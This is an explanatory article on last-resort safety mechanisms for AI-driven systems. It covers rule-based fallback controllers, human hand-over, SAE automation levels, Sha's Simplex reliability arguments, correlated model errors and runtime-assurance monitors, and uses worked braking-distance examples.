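# Rule-based fallback and human hand-over as last-resort safety mechanisms for AI systems

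## What are fallback and hand-over, and when are they needed?

Fallback and hand-over are the two usual last resorts when operators can no longer trust an AI system with a task. In a fallback, a simpler controller, usually one that follows fixed rules, takes over and brings the system to a state where it can do little harm. In a hand-over, a person takes over, either operating the system directly or making a decision for it. Both ideas come from older kinds of automation. *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi et al., 2021), a review of engineering practice, treats some such plan as essential for any AI system whose failure could cause harm or loss.

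A driverless car is travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when spray from a lorry coats its sensors, and the software that locates other vehicles starts to produce nonsense. The primary controller has been driving until now. It is capable, but it was largely learned from data and nobody has fully verified it. A separate component, the monitor, checks throughout the trip whether the primary controller may keep control. When the sensor readings stop agreeing with one another, the monitor passes control to the fallback controller, a much simpler program that may do no more than hold the lane, switch on the hazard lights and brake. At a steady deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car stops in six seconds, after travelling 90 metres.

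If someone is sitting in the driver's seat, the car could ask that person to take over instead. The person's aim may differ from the fallback controller's, since a driver who can see the road might continue the trip. But if the person needs six seconds to look up and understand the situation, the car will travel 180 metres at full speed in that time, and something has to drive it until the person is ready.

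In a general design called runtime assurance, a monitor and a fallback keep an unverified primary controller within safe limits. The Simplex architecture is the version that switches from a complex controller to a simple, verified one. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, stress that the two controllers are meant to be very unequal. The fallback, which only has to stop a car rather than drive it across a city, is made less capable so that engineers can analyse and predict its behaviour.

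### Why a last resort is needed

In conventional safety engineering, engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace how each failure would affect the rest of the system. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, explain why nobody can complete that list for a learned controller. Developers train a neural network on examples instead of specifying what it should do in every situation. Its behavior outside those examples is largely unpredictable, and changing a single pixel can be enough to change an image classifier's answer.

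Traffic situations, like the network itself, are too varied to test completely. Suppose a developer describes them by yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining or whether a cyclist is in view. With *n* features there are 2ⁿ combinations, so thirty features already give more than a billion, too many to sample them all. As an example of a combination that testing can miss, Rueß and Burton cite a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode. The crash required several individually ordinary conditions to occur together, including a white truck, a brightly lit sky behind it, and a particular height and angle of the truck relative to the car.

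More testing reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, and formal proof is difficult for networks as large as modern ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a gap will remain whatever developers do before release, and that the practical answer is to limit the learned controller's authority while it runs. Rueß and Burton describe the same arrangement and see its appeal, because engineers can build the monitor and the switch by traditional methods. But they think it suits a rather small class of systems, those with some learned functions added to otherwise conventional automation. They also doubt that a person can serve as the last resort in many cases, since an emergency braking system, for example, has to act faster than any human could.

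Situations that call for a fallback are easier to list than to detect. *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering body SAE International, lists two. The first is a failure in the driving system or the vehicle that prevents reliable driving, such as a dead radar. The second is an exit from the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions the system was built for. For example, a motorway feature that depends on visible lane markings can keep driving through a short stretch of faded markings, but has to give up control after a longer one. A neural network that confidently misclassifies a white truck as sky fits neither category well, because no part has broken and the car is on the kind of road it was built for. A monitor that relies on the same faulty perception will also miss the error.

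### Safe states and the minimal risk condition

A safe state is one in which a system can remain without posing an unacceptable risk. For road vehicles, the corresponding term is the minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. What counts as minimal risk depends on the circumstances. According to *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights, whereas a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser range sensor) might do best to stop where it is.

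Sources disagree on whether a car that has stopped in a live traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. SAE International's definition allows it, because what counts can vary with the type of failure and the operating conditions. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objected that this holds a poorly equipped car to a standard based on its own limited capabilities, and proposed splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best that the car can achieve with whatever still works. The *expected* condition is the best that a fully working driving system could achieve with the same vehicle on the same road.

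If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, the two are the same, because no driving system could reach the shoulder and stopping in the lane is the best possible outcome. If the car hits a deer and loses its sensors, they differ. The vehicle could still roll to the shoulder, but its driving system can't detect whether the way is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the right thing to do, but it is still a failure of the driving system. One drawback of the proposal, which its author concedes, is that someone has to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, and a brake actuator could fall on either side. The distinction is still useful because a developer who reports that a car "reached a minimal risk condition" may mean either one.

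The terminology is still changing. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems in June 2026. Under proposed guidance to those rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, but the guidance leaves open how it gets there. A draft amendment of May 2026, also catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs, uses the term "mitigated" risk condition, which is arguably more accurate than "minimal" for a car stopped in a motorway lane.

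### Systems that can stop and systems that must carry on

The crudest last resort is to switch the system off, which works if the machine is harmless without power. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) point out that this can be extremely dangerous in a moving car or an aircraft, where someone or something must keep steering. They therefore treat shutdown as a special case of hand-over. To shut down safely, the system must do much more than stop issuing commands; it must enter a state from which a human controller can proceed safely.

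Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can deal with a failure by stopping, and fail-operational if it has to keep working. A car is mostly fail-safe, but it still needs steering, brakes and electrical power for the six seconds it takes to stop. SAE International's examples therefore include a backup power source and a redundant computing module. A car may also drive at restricted speed in a "limp-home mode" until it reaches a place to stop.

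An aeroplane in flight cannot pull over and stop as a car can, so its fallback must keep it in the air, in control and clear of other traffic until it lands, which may be hours away. A small drone falls between the car and the aeroplane, since it can hover or land where it is, but only while it has battery charge and suitable ground beneath it. A fallback controller that only has to brake in a straight line can be very simple, but one that must fly an approach in a crosswind has to do a good part of the primary controller's job, which makes it harder to verify.

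### Deterministic, rule-based and verified

A fallback can be deterministic without being trustworthy, though people often use "deterministic" to mean "trustworthy". A controller is deterministic if the same inputs and internal state always produce the same output. It is rule-based if it follows instructions that one person wrote and another can read. It is verified if engineers have shown, by proof or exhaustive analysis and under stated assumptions, that it meets a specification. A controller can have any one of these properties without the others.

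A neural network with frozen weights can be deterministic if the hardware performs the arithmetic the same way each time. Investigators can then replay an accident and reproduce the network's mistake, but they may still not know why it made the mistake or what it would have done if, for example, a truck in the scene had been a different colour.

A rule can be easy to understand and still be wrong. Suppose a fallback's only rule is to brake at 5 metres per second squared if there is a stationary obstacle within 40 metres. A car needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), that is 22.5 metres, and the rule works. At 30 metres per second, it is 90 metres, and because the rule is deterministic, the car will hit the obstacle at about 80 km/h every time.

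An engineer could verify this rule for speeds up to 20 metres per second (72 km/h), at which the stopping distance is exactly 40 metres. The proof would hold only on a road with enough grip to stop the car in that distance. On ice that permits braking at only 2 metres per second squared, the limit falls to about 45 km/h. The proof also assumes that the brakes respond at once and that the car has detected the obstacle at 40 metres. The detection assumption is a problem for a controller that takes over because perception has failed.

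Software without neural networks can lack determinism too. Rueß and Burton cite a NASA study of a program that controlled vehicle acceleration. Many of the program's threads could access the sensor readings at unpredictable moments, so the result might depend on timing. The investigators judged the software "untestable". Researchers have proved limited properties of some neural networks, but they cannot yet completely verify the large ones that drive cars.

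### Who acts as the fallback

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that this is still the prevalent scheme and that many of its users misunderstand it. Much of the confusion disappears if one reads Levels 2, 3 and 4 as specifying who is supposed to respond when the automation can't continue.

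At Level 2 of driving automation, the fallback is an attentive driver. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it all the time and step in when needed, without waiting for a warning.

A Level 3 car calls a human driver back to take over. The system does all the driving within its domain, so the person need not watch the road but must be ready to respond to a request or to an obvious fault such as a burst tyre. In SAE International's example, a car that loses a radar sensor issues the request, then slows down and keeps driving for several seconds while the person gets ready. If the person never responds, a separate vehicle function may stop the car in its lane. Some Level 3 cars can also pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder, but this doesn't make them Level 4, because they can't do it whenever it is needed.

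At Level 4, the vehicle itself performs the fallback. After a failure it might switch on its hazard lights, park on the shoulder and summon help. Its designers may even prevent a passenger from taking over because they believe this would raise the risk of a crash. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, as Božović notes in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (2026). The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 depends on the earlier dispute about live lanes. If any stop counts as a minimal risk condition, a car that simply halts where it is when its driver fails to respond would qualify as Level 4, and Level 3 would be empty. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society persuasively made this argument for the stricter, "expected" reading.

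Carmakers have been losing interest in Level 3 systems, which rely on a driver to take over when asked. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, BMW is discontinuing its system in the revised 7 Series, and observers expect Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. The reasons are largely commercial: sensors are expensive, demand is weak, and the manufacturer's liability begins at Level 3. This pushes the industry towards cars that the driver must supervise at all times or cars that can handle failures without a driver.

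### Handing over control or handing over a decision

A car that can drive without a human may still request help from one. SAE International distinguishes remote driving, in which a distant person brakes and steers in real time, from remote assistance, in which the person supplies information or a new goal and the car keeps doing all the driving. In one of its examples, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In another, the assistant draws a new path around unannounced roadworks and the car follows it.

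The two kinds of hand-over make different demands on the person. Someone who takes the wheel must understand the scene within the time budget, the interval before the system gives up control or reaches its limit. There is more time to answer a question about a bag because the car is already stationary, though it may be holding up traffic. A wrong answer also does less immediate damage than a steering mistake, as long as the car still perceives and brakes for whatever is on the suggested path.

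That condition also limits what advice can achieve. A remote assistant can help a car that sees the road but can't interpret it. Advice can't help the car blinded by spray on the motorway until its fallback controller has brought it to a stop, so remote assistance can supplement a fallback but not replace one. It has nevertheless become routine enough in running driverless fleets that the industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, AVSC (2026), has published guidance on training and assessing the people who do it.

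## Why use simple rules instead of a second learned model?

A second learned controller could keep driving where a simple rule can only brake. Using one as a backup, much as aircraft carry spare engines and computers, relies on the belief that software becomes more robust when engineers build it in several different ways. Sha (2001), one of the designers of the Simplex architecture, questioned that belief.

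An identical copy of the first model would be a poor fallback. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) points out that replication gives no protection against a design error, because every copy contains it. Replication also makes upgrades difficult. If an engineer upgrades one of three voting computers, the other two outvote it however good the upgrade is. If the engineer upgrades two and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

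Sha and his colleagues preferred "analytic redundancy", in which two components may behave quite differently as long as both meet the same basic requirements. For example, an oxygen mask can back up a pressurised cabin because either can keep the passengers alive. It is harder to decide whether the backup should be about as capable as the main component or much simpler, like the mask.

### Sha's reliability model

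*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, lecture slides based on Sha's own, starts from three postulates. First, complexity causes bugs, so a more complex project is harder to make reliable, other things being equal. Second, bugs differ in difficulty, so developers fix the obvious ones quickly but may never find the last few. Third, budgets are finite, so a team that writes three versions of a program has only a third of the effort to spend on each.

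Sha turned these into a formula for the probability *R* that a program runs for a time *t* without failing:

*R* = exp(−*kCt*/*E*)

The failure rate is *kC*/*E*, where *C* is the program's complexity, *E* is the effort spent on it and *k* is a constant. Doubling the complexity therefore doubles the failure rate, and doubling the effort halves it. Each further unit of effort reduces the failure rate by less than the one before. The formula is a postulate too, not a measured law, and many other formulas would also fit the first two assumptions.

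Suppose a team spends its whole budget on one version, and *kCt*/*E* is 0.1. The probability of finishing without a failure is then e^(−0.1), or 0.905. If the team instead splits the same effort equally among three equally complex versions, the exponent triples and each version's reliability drops to 0.741. A majority vote gives the right output when at least two versions work. If the versions fail independently, the probability of this is 3*r*² − 2*r*³, where *r* is the reliability of each version. The result is 0.833, so the three-version system is less reliable than the single version.

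Now suppose the team splits the budget evenly between a complex controller and a core a tenth as complex, which only has to keep the system safe. The core's exponent is 0.1 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.02, which gives a reliability of 0.980 for the safety function alone. The complex controller's reliability falls to 0.819 on half its former budget, so the system will need its fallback more often, but the probability of losing the safety function falls from 9.5% to 2%.

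Spending more on the voting design would make it more reliable, but still not the most reliable option. Three versions built with the full effort each, at three times the cost, reach a reliability of 0.975. Another version of the same slides uses the example of a component with a mean time to failure of ten years. After one year, reliability is again 0.905 for the single component and 0.975 for the vote. After fifteen years, the single component is more reliable, at 0.22 compared with 0.13 for the vote, because a majority vote only helps while each voter is more likely to be working than not.

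How much of this depends on the exact formula? Suppose effort is less productive than Sha assumed, so that a team must quadruple it to halve the failure rate. Splitting the budget then costs less, and voting beats the single version:

| Design, same total budget | Doubling effort halves the failure rate (Sha) | Quadrupling effort halves the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 0.905 | 0.905 |
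| Three versions, majority vote | 0.833 | 0.932 |
| Simple core, half the effort (safety function only) | 0.980 | 0.986 |

So Sha's case against diversity depends on the formula. His case for a simple core is fairly robust, because the core is so much less complex that it does better in both columns.

A rule-based fallback has this advantage only if its whole core is simple. The core includes the monitor that decides when to switch, the switch itself, and everything else the fallback depends on. Under Sha's formula, the core is more reliable than a single version if its share of the complexity is smaller than its share of the effort. If the core gets half the effort, a monitor that raises its complexity from a tenth to half of the single version's would cancel the whole gain.

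Sha's later paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, says that besides checking the fallback's own logic, engineers must verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the fallback and that the fallback runs on time. A correct braking program can still fail if the primary controller overwrites its memory or takes all of the processor's time.

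Some evidence supports the postulates themselves. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reproduces data from an experiment in which researchers removed bugs from a program one at a time. Removing the third bug cut the probability of failure per input about fortyfold, from 0.107 to 0.0026. Removing the next three cut it by a factor of only 3.4 in total. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from this trend that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability a flight-control system needs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

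The first postulate is less certain. Hatton (1997) reviewed several studies in which small components had disproportionately many bugs, and warned against assuming that dividing a design into smaller pieces makes it more reliable. If a core a tenth the size of the original had three times as many bugs as its size suggests, its reliability in the worked example would be 0.942 instead of 0.980. That is still better than 0.905, but being short isn't enough to make a program safe.

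### Checking an answer can be cheaper than finding one

In Sha's best-known illustration, a student named Joe has to write a program that sorts a list. He knows bubble sort, a slow method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order. He also half remembers quicksort, which is much faster but more complicated, and he has a 50% chance of getting it right. A correct program earns an A if it is fast and a B if it is slow, while an incorrect one earns an F.

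If Joe submits quicksort alone, he has an even chance of an A or an F. If he submits bubble sort, he is sure of a B. His best option is to run quicksort, check the result and fall back on bubble sort if the check fails. He then has an even chance of an A or a B.

The sorted output must contain all the original items as well as be in order. If the list is 5, 2, 9 and a faulty program returns 2, 2, 9, the output is in order but the 5 is missing. Sha's fuller design therefore lets the fast program rearrange items only through a small verified component, which stops it from adding, deleting or altering any of them. The component then goes through the output once to check the order. If the output fails this check, or the fast program doesn't finish before a timer runs out, verified bubble sort sorts the list instead.

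Checking that a list of a million items is sorted takes just under a million comparisons. Sorting it takes roughly 20 million with a good quicksort and up to 500 billion with bubble sort. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (Pike, 2009) retells the example with bubble sort as the checker, since bubble sort needs only one pass over a list that is already sorted. The checker can be a simple algorithm that is slow in general, because it has little to do when the answer is right.

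The guarantee holds no matter what does the fast sorting. Sha notes that even a person could do it. This makes the idea attractive for learned controllers, because nobody has to understand a neural network to reject its bad outputs.

Unlike sorting a list, steering a vehicle often has no correct answer to check a command against. Sha therefore proposes a weaker check, which is whether the vehicle would remain in a state from which the simple controller could keep it stable. The system rejects any command that might take the vehicle outside that set of states and accepts all others. Many accepted commands will be clumsy or inefficient, but the simple controller will still be able to take over and keep the vehicle stable.

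Finding a good path is also much harder than checking one for collisions. If a planner can choose among 25 combinations of steering and acceleration at each of ten steps, there are about 95 trillion possible paths. Checking one proposed path of 50 points against 20 obstacles takes 1,000 distance calculations. The check can't establish that the path is the best one, which would require a search, but a path doesn't have to be the best to be safe. The check is only reliable if the list of obstacles is correct.

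Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight-control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Sha measures complexity by the number of states that engineers still need to check, so he counts the old laws as simple. This is a little generous, because long use is good evidence but weaker than proof, and the laws had been used on a different aircraft.

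### Why testing cannot replace proof

Enough driving without a failure can reasonably replace a proof that a second learned model is safe, if a moderate failure rate is acceptable. But engineers often require life-critical systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and demonstrating that rate through driving alone would take impractically long.

If a system fails at a constant rate λ, its probability of running for *T* hours without failure is e^(−λ*T*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per billion hours, the developer needs a failure-free test so long that a system with exactly that rate would pass only 5% of the time. Solving e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05 gives *T* = ln 20/λ, which is about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years for one machine.

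Running many copies at once shortens the test. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would reach the required number of hours in about eight years. But they would have to do so without a single failure, in conditions that represent all future use. The software also couldn't be updated during that time. The calculation applies only to the version under test, so a developer who retrains the model every few months would never finish.

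Butler and Finelli reached a similar result for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies being tested at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini drew much the same conclusion about ultra-high dependability in another 1993 paper. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* discusses that paper alongside IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. The standard recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way.

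A proof avoids the problem because it covers every case at once. The stopping-distance formula shows at which speeds and decelerations the 40-metre braking rule works, so engineers don't need to test speeds one by one. Simple rules make such proofs feasible. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that engineers can formally verify a system only if they design it for that purpose, and can accurately analyse its reliability only if few of its components interact.

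Rules also make it easier to check a program for unintended behavior. Aviation software standards ask developers to show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. For a rule-based program, engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement and question any code that has none. Cofer (2020) observes in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that nothing in a learned component can be traced to the designers' intent in this way.

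Nobody has shown by experiment that proof gives better results than diversity at a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that the comparison would require the same impossibly long tests, so the choice between the two has to rest on reasoning. Other engineers can inspect the steps and assumptions of a proof, whereas the argument for diversity depends on a single assumption that is very hard to check, that the versions fail independently.

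### Models that fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several components meant to back each other up. If two driving models were trained on footage with no overturned lorries, both may misclassify the first one they encounter.

Suppose the primary model and its backup each fail on one input in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. But the backup takes over only on inputs on which the primary has failed, and these are likely to be harder than average. If the backup fails on a tenth of them, both fail on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often. The backup's average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a backup.

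Butler and Finelli showed how much a system's probability of failure can depend on whether its programs err independently. They considered three programs that vote once a second, each with a one-in-a-million probability of error per vote. If the errors are independent, the system has about a one-in-100-million probability of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the probability could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. A test of realistic length cannot establish whether the errors are independent. If the programs err together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably reveal no joint errors.

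In the best-known experiment on ordinary software, separately written versions of a program did not fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions written and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on about seven inputs in 10,000. Butler and Finelli report that versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, and that Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence.

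Researchers have found the same pattern in language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

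Shared developers and architectures explain part of the overlap in models' errors, but more accurate models still had more similar errors after the researchers controlled for both. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure, and suggests that changing the architecture may not be enough to reverse it. This is a problem for using a second model as a backup, since a developer would naturally want the most accurate one available.

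Some of the more striking figures are easy to misread. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular blind spot. The 60% figure from Kim and Garg's team measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often the second model is wrong when the first one is.

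Quizzes and forecasts are also very different from driving. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) is a little closer because it includes image classifiers. It found correlated errors among those too, though the correlations were more widespread among language models fine-tuned to classify text. None of these studies measures the correlation between two driving systems' errors, but they do make independence a poor starting assumption.

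Diversity between models can still reduce shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. They estimated how different two models were by compressing their answers to unrelated prompts, since texts with shared patterns compress better together. They also measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer beyond the rate expected by chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore roughly halve the excess, but it would not remove it.

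### Complexity hidden behind a simple rule

A simple rule can also fail for the same reason as the primary controller. An engineer can verify the one line of code in the 40-metre braking rule, but if the rule relies on the primary controller's neural network to detect obstacles, it will still miss whatever the network misses.

If the core needs a perception system six-tenths as complex as the original controller, its complexity rises from 0.1 to 0.7. With half the team's effort spent on the core, Sha's formula then puts its reliability at 0.869, down from 0.980. The team would have achieved higher reliability by putting all its effort into one version.

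Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes this difficulty in a laboratory with small cars. A camera-based system located the cars, but its estimates were sometimes wrong, and the cars occasionally collided. Crenshaw used the Simplex architecture to improve the perception system itself. The improved system located the cars correctly at least 99% of the time and gave a confidence level for each location, so that other components could stop a car whose position was uncertain. This was an improvement, but an error rate of up to 1% is still far above the failure rates that engineers try to prove.

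Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. His example is an aircraft that taxis by camera, with a neural network estimating how far it is from the centre line. The monitors check this estimate against a separate one from satellite positioning, conventional image processing or inertial sensors, whichever is most reliable at the time. When the team deliberately did an afternoon run with a network trained only on morning images, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

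This is a good answer, but it is no longer very simple, and it relies on diversity among the monitors. Simplicity and diversity, which Sha presented as opposing approaches, are compatible here. Each method is conventional enough for engineers to analyse. Because the methods depend on different physical signals, there is more reason to expect them to fail separately than if two teams had trained two networks on similar images.

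*Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2012) proposes that every system has a minimum complexity that no design can remove. Designers can, however, keep that complexity away from the critical parts. The paper's example is the Canadian rule that a nuclear plant's safety systems must be separate from the systems that run it. A reactor's shutdown system can be simple partly because it can act on a few direct measurements. No sensor in a car directly measures whether a pedestrian is ahead, but a radar that measures only the distance to the nearest large object comes closer to a direct measurement than a camera and a neural network do. A car that relied on this radar as its fallback would sometimes stop unnecessarily for objects that a more capable system would recognise as harmless.

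A proof also covers only the requirements in the specification. An engineer can prove that a fallback never hits a stationary object ahead, but the car may still stop abruptly in front of a lorry if the specification leaves out traffic behind. Sha's sorting program has a smaller version of the same problem. If a hospital sorts its patients by urgency, a program can sort every patient correctly and still put someone who has just arrived ahead of an equally urgent patient who has waited for three hours. The proof is still correct, because waiting time was not part of the specification.

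Sha's argument is also about complexity rather than learning as such, so a small network that engineers could verify might serve as a fallback, while a rule book with ten thousand interacting exceptions might not. Rules have the advantage because people can usually keep them small, can read them and can prove things about them with existing methods. That advantage shrinks as the fallback has to do more.

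## How does the system know when to switch?

A fallback controller helps only if it takes over early enough. A car that starts braking one metre from a wall will hit it, even if engineers have thoroughly verified the braking program. Under Sha's rule, the monitor rejects any command that might leave the fallback unable to keep the vehicle stable, so it must be able to recognise such commands in time.

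### Allowed states and safe states

A system's state consists of the numbers engineers need to predict how it will move, such as a car's position and speed. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) distinguish two sets of states. The *allowed set* contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. For a car approaching a wall, that is every state in which it has not yet hit the wall. A car 60 centimetres from the wall and travelling at 160 km/h is still in the allowed set, although no brakes could stop it in time.

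The *safe set* is the part of the allowed set from which a given controller can obey the rules indefinitely. If the system starts in this set under that controller, it never leaves, a property called forward invariance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central idea in safe control, because a system that meets a constraint now may not be able to meet it later.

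A safe set is defined for a particular controller. A fallback that can steer as well as brake has a larger safe set than one that can only brake, because it can steer around some obstacles that are too close to stop for. The largest safe set that any controller could achieve is called the viability kernel. Engineers can rarely compute it exactly, so they usually settle for a smaller set that they can prove is safe. If the set is smaller than it needs to be, the monitor will switch too early and waste some of the primary controller's ability, while if it is too large, the monitor will switch too late for the fallback to keep the system safe.

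### The braking calculation

For a car that can only brake, the fallback must act while the distance *d* to the obstacle satisfies

*d* ≥ *vτ* + *v*²/2*a*

where *v* is the speed, *a* the deceleration and *τ* the delay before the brakes take hold. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a delay of 0.3 seconds uses up 6 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 33 metres, so the fallback has to act at least 39 metres away. If a person is the fallback, *τ* includes the time that person needs to take over and can be many times longer.

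On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the required distance rises to 73 metres. A monitor that still uses the dry-road figure will switch at 39 metres, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 50 km/h. The 39-metre guarantee, like the proof of the 40-metre rule, holds only if the road provides the assumed grip.

The dry-road guarantee depends on the margin *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*, which is the distance left after an emergency stop, ignoring the delay. When the car brakes at exactly *a*, both *d* and *v*²/2*a* shrink at the rate *v*, so *h* stays constant. A margin that starts at zero or above therefore stays there, a property called forward invariance. If the real deceleration is only half of *a*, then *v*²/2*a* shrinks at half that rate. The margin then falls throughout the stop and can become negative even though the fallback works as designed.

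The formula also assumes the car keeps a constant speed during the delay. If the primary controller accelerates the car at 3 metres per second squared until the brakes take hold, the required distance on the dry road is about 42.5 metres instead of 39. An engineer who doesn't trust the primary controller should use the larger figure.

The usual way to handle uncertain road conditions is to use a robust safe set, which Schoellig and colleagues describe as a set that the system can't leave under any disturbance within stated bounds. A stochastic version allows a small probability of leaving. If the bounds include wet roads, the monitor will switch at 73 metres in all weather, which is 34 metres earlier than necessary on a dry road. Estimating the grip while driving instead allows later switching in good conditions, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate.

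### Checking a safe set computed in advance

Hobbs and colleagues give two basic switching algorithms. One relies on a safe set that engineers have worked out before the system runs. At each update, the monitor does the following:

1. It reads the current state and the primary controller's proposed command.
2. It predicts the next state if the system carries out that command.
3. If the predicted state is in the safe set, it lets the command through.
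4. Otherwise, it applies the fallback's command instead.

If the system is in the safe set now, it will still be there at the next update, because both the fallback and any command that passes the check keep it there. The same reasoning applies at each later update, so the guarantee continues to hold.

Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second, the brakes respond at once and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second on the dry road, where it needs 33.3 metres to stop. When the car is 36 metres from the obstacle, another tenth of a second at the same speed would bring it to 34 metres, so the monitor accepts the command. At 34 metres, the next step would bring it to 32, so the monitor rejects the command and the car stops 70 centimetres short of the obstacle. A monitor that checked only the current state would have accepted the command at 34 metres and started braking at 32, and the car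 would have hit the obstacle at about 14 km/h.

The interval between checks is part of the safety argument. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) presents a method for automatically generating two kinds of proof. The first shows that the monitor samples often enough to catch every dangerous change in time. The second shows that the system will return to a lower level of risk within a fixed time.

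The fallback must start when the margin *h* falls to a chosen threshold. Two formulas in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues reverse this condition. A monitor that followed them literally would brake when the car had plenty of room and leave the primary controller in charge when it had none. The tutorial's step-by-step algorithms are correct.

Checking whether a state is in a known safe set takes very little computing power, but finding the set can take an enormous amount. One standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, works backwards from the forbidden states on a grid to find every state from which a collision is unavoidable. With 100 grid values for each variable, a model with position and speed has 10,000 grid points, while a realistic car model with eight variables has ten quadrillion. Engineers can use simpler methods for complicated systems, but these tend to give safe sets much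 smaller than necessary.

### Simulating the fallback

The other algorithm avoids computing a large safe set. The monitor simulates the fallback at every update instead:

1. It predicts the next state if the system carries out the primary controller's command.
2. From that state, it simulates the fallback for a fixed number of steps.
3. It checks that every simulated state is allowed and that the last one lies in a small set already known to be safe.
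4. If both conditions hold, it lets the primary controller's command through. Otherwise, it applies the fallback's command.

For a car, the known safe set might be all states in which it is stationary and clear of obstacles. An aircraft can't stop, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circular holding pattern, and for a spacecraft they suggest a safe orbit. If the simulation didn't have to end in the safe set, it could miss a crash. A car braking from 20 metres per second takes 3.3 seconds to stop, so a three-second simulation would end with the car still moving at 2 metres per second, possibly only 10 centimetres from the wall.

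Simulation adapts more easily when a new obstacle appears or the road becomes slippery, because the monitor only has to update its model and simulate again, rather than recompute the whole set. But the prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes, and it can miss hazards between the simulated points. At 20 metres per second with ten points a second, the points are 2 metres apart, so the monitor could miss a thin barrier across the road unless it checks the space between them or adds a margin.

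Many designs combine simulation with a safe set that engineers compute in advance. The larger the set, the shorter the simulation needed to reach it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a system that stores some facts about each of several fallbacks in advance and uses them to build safe sets for the current situation while it runs. In one test, a fallback intervened only about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. The method was safe in simulated tests, but on physical hardware the researchers found effects missing from their model and had to add a safety margin.

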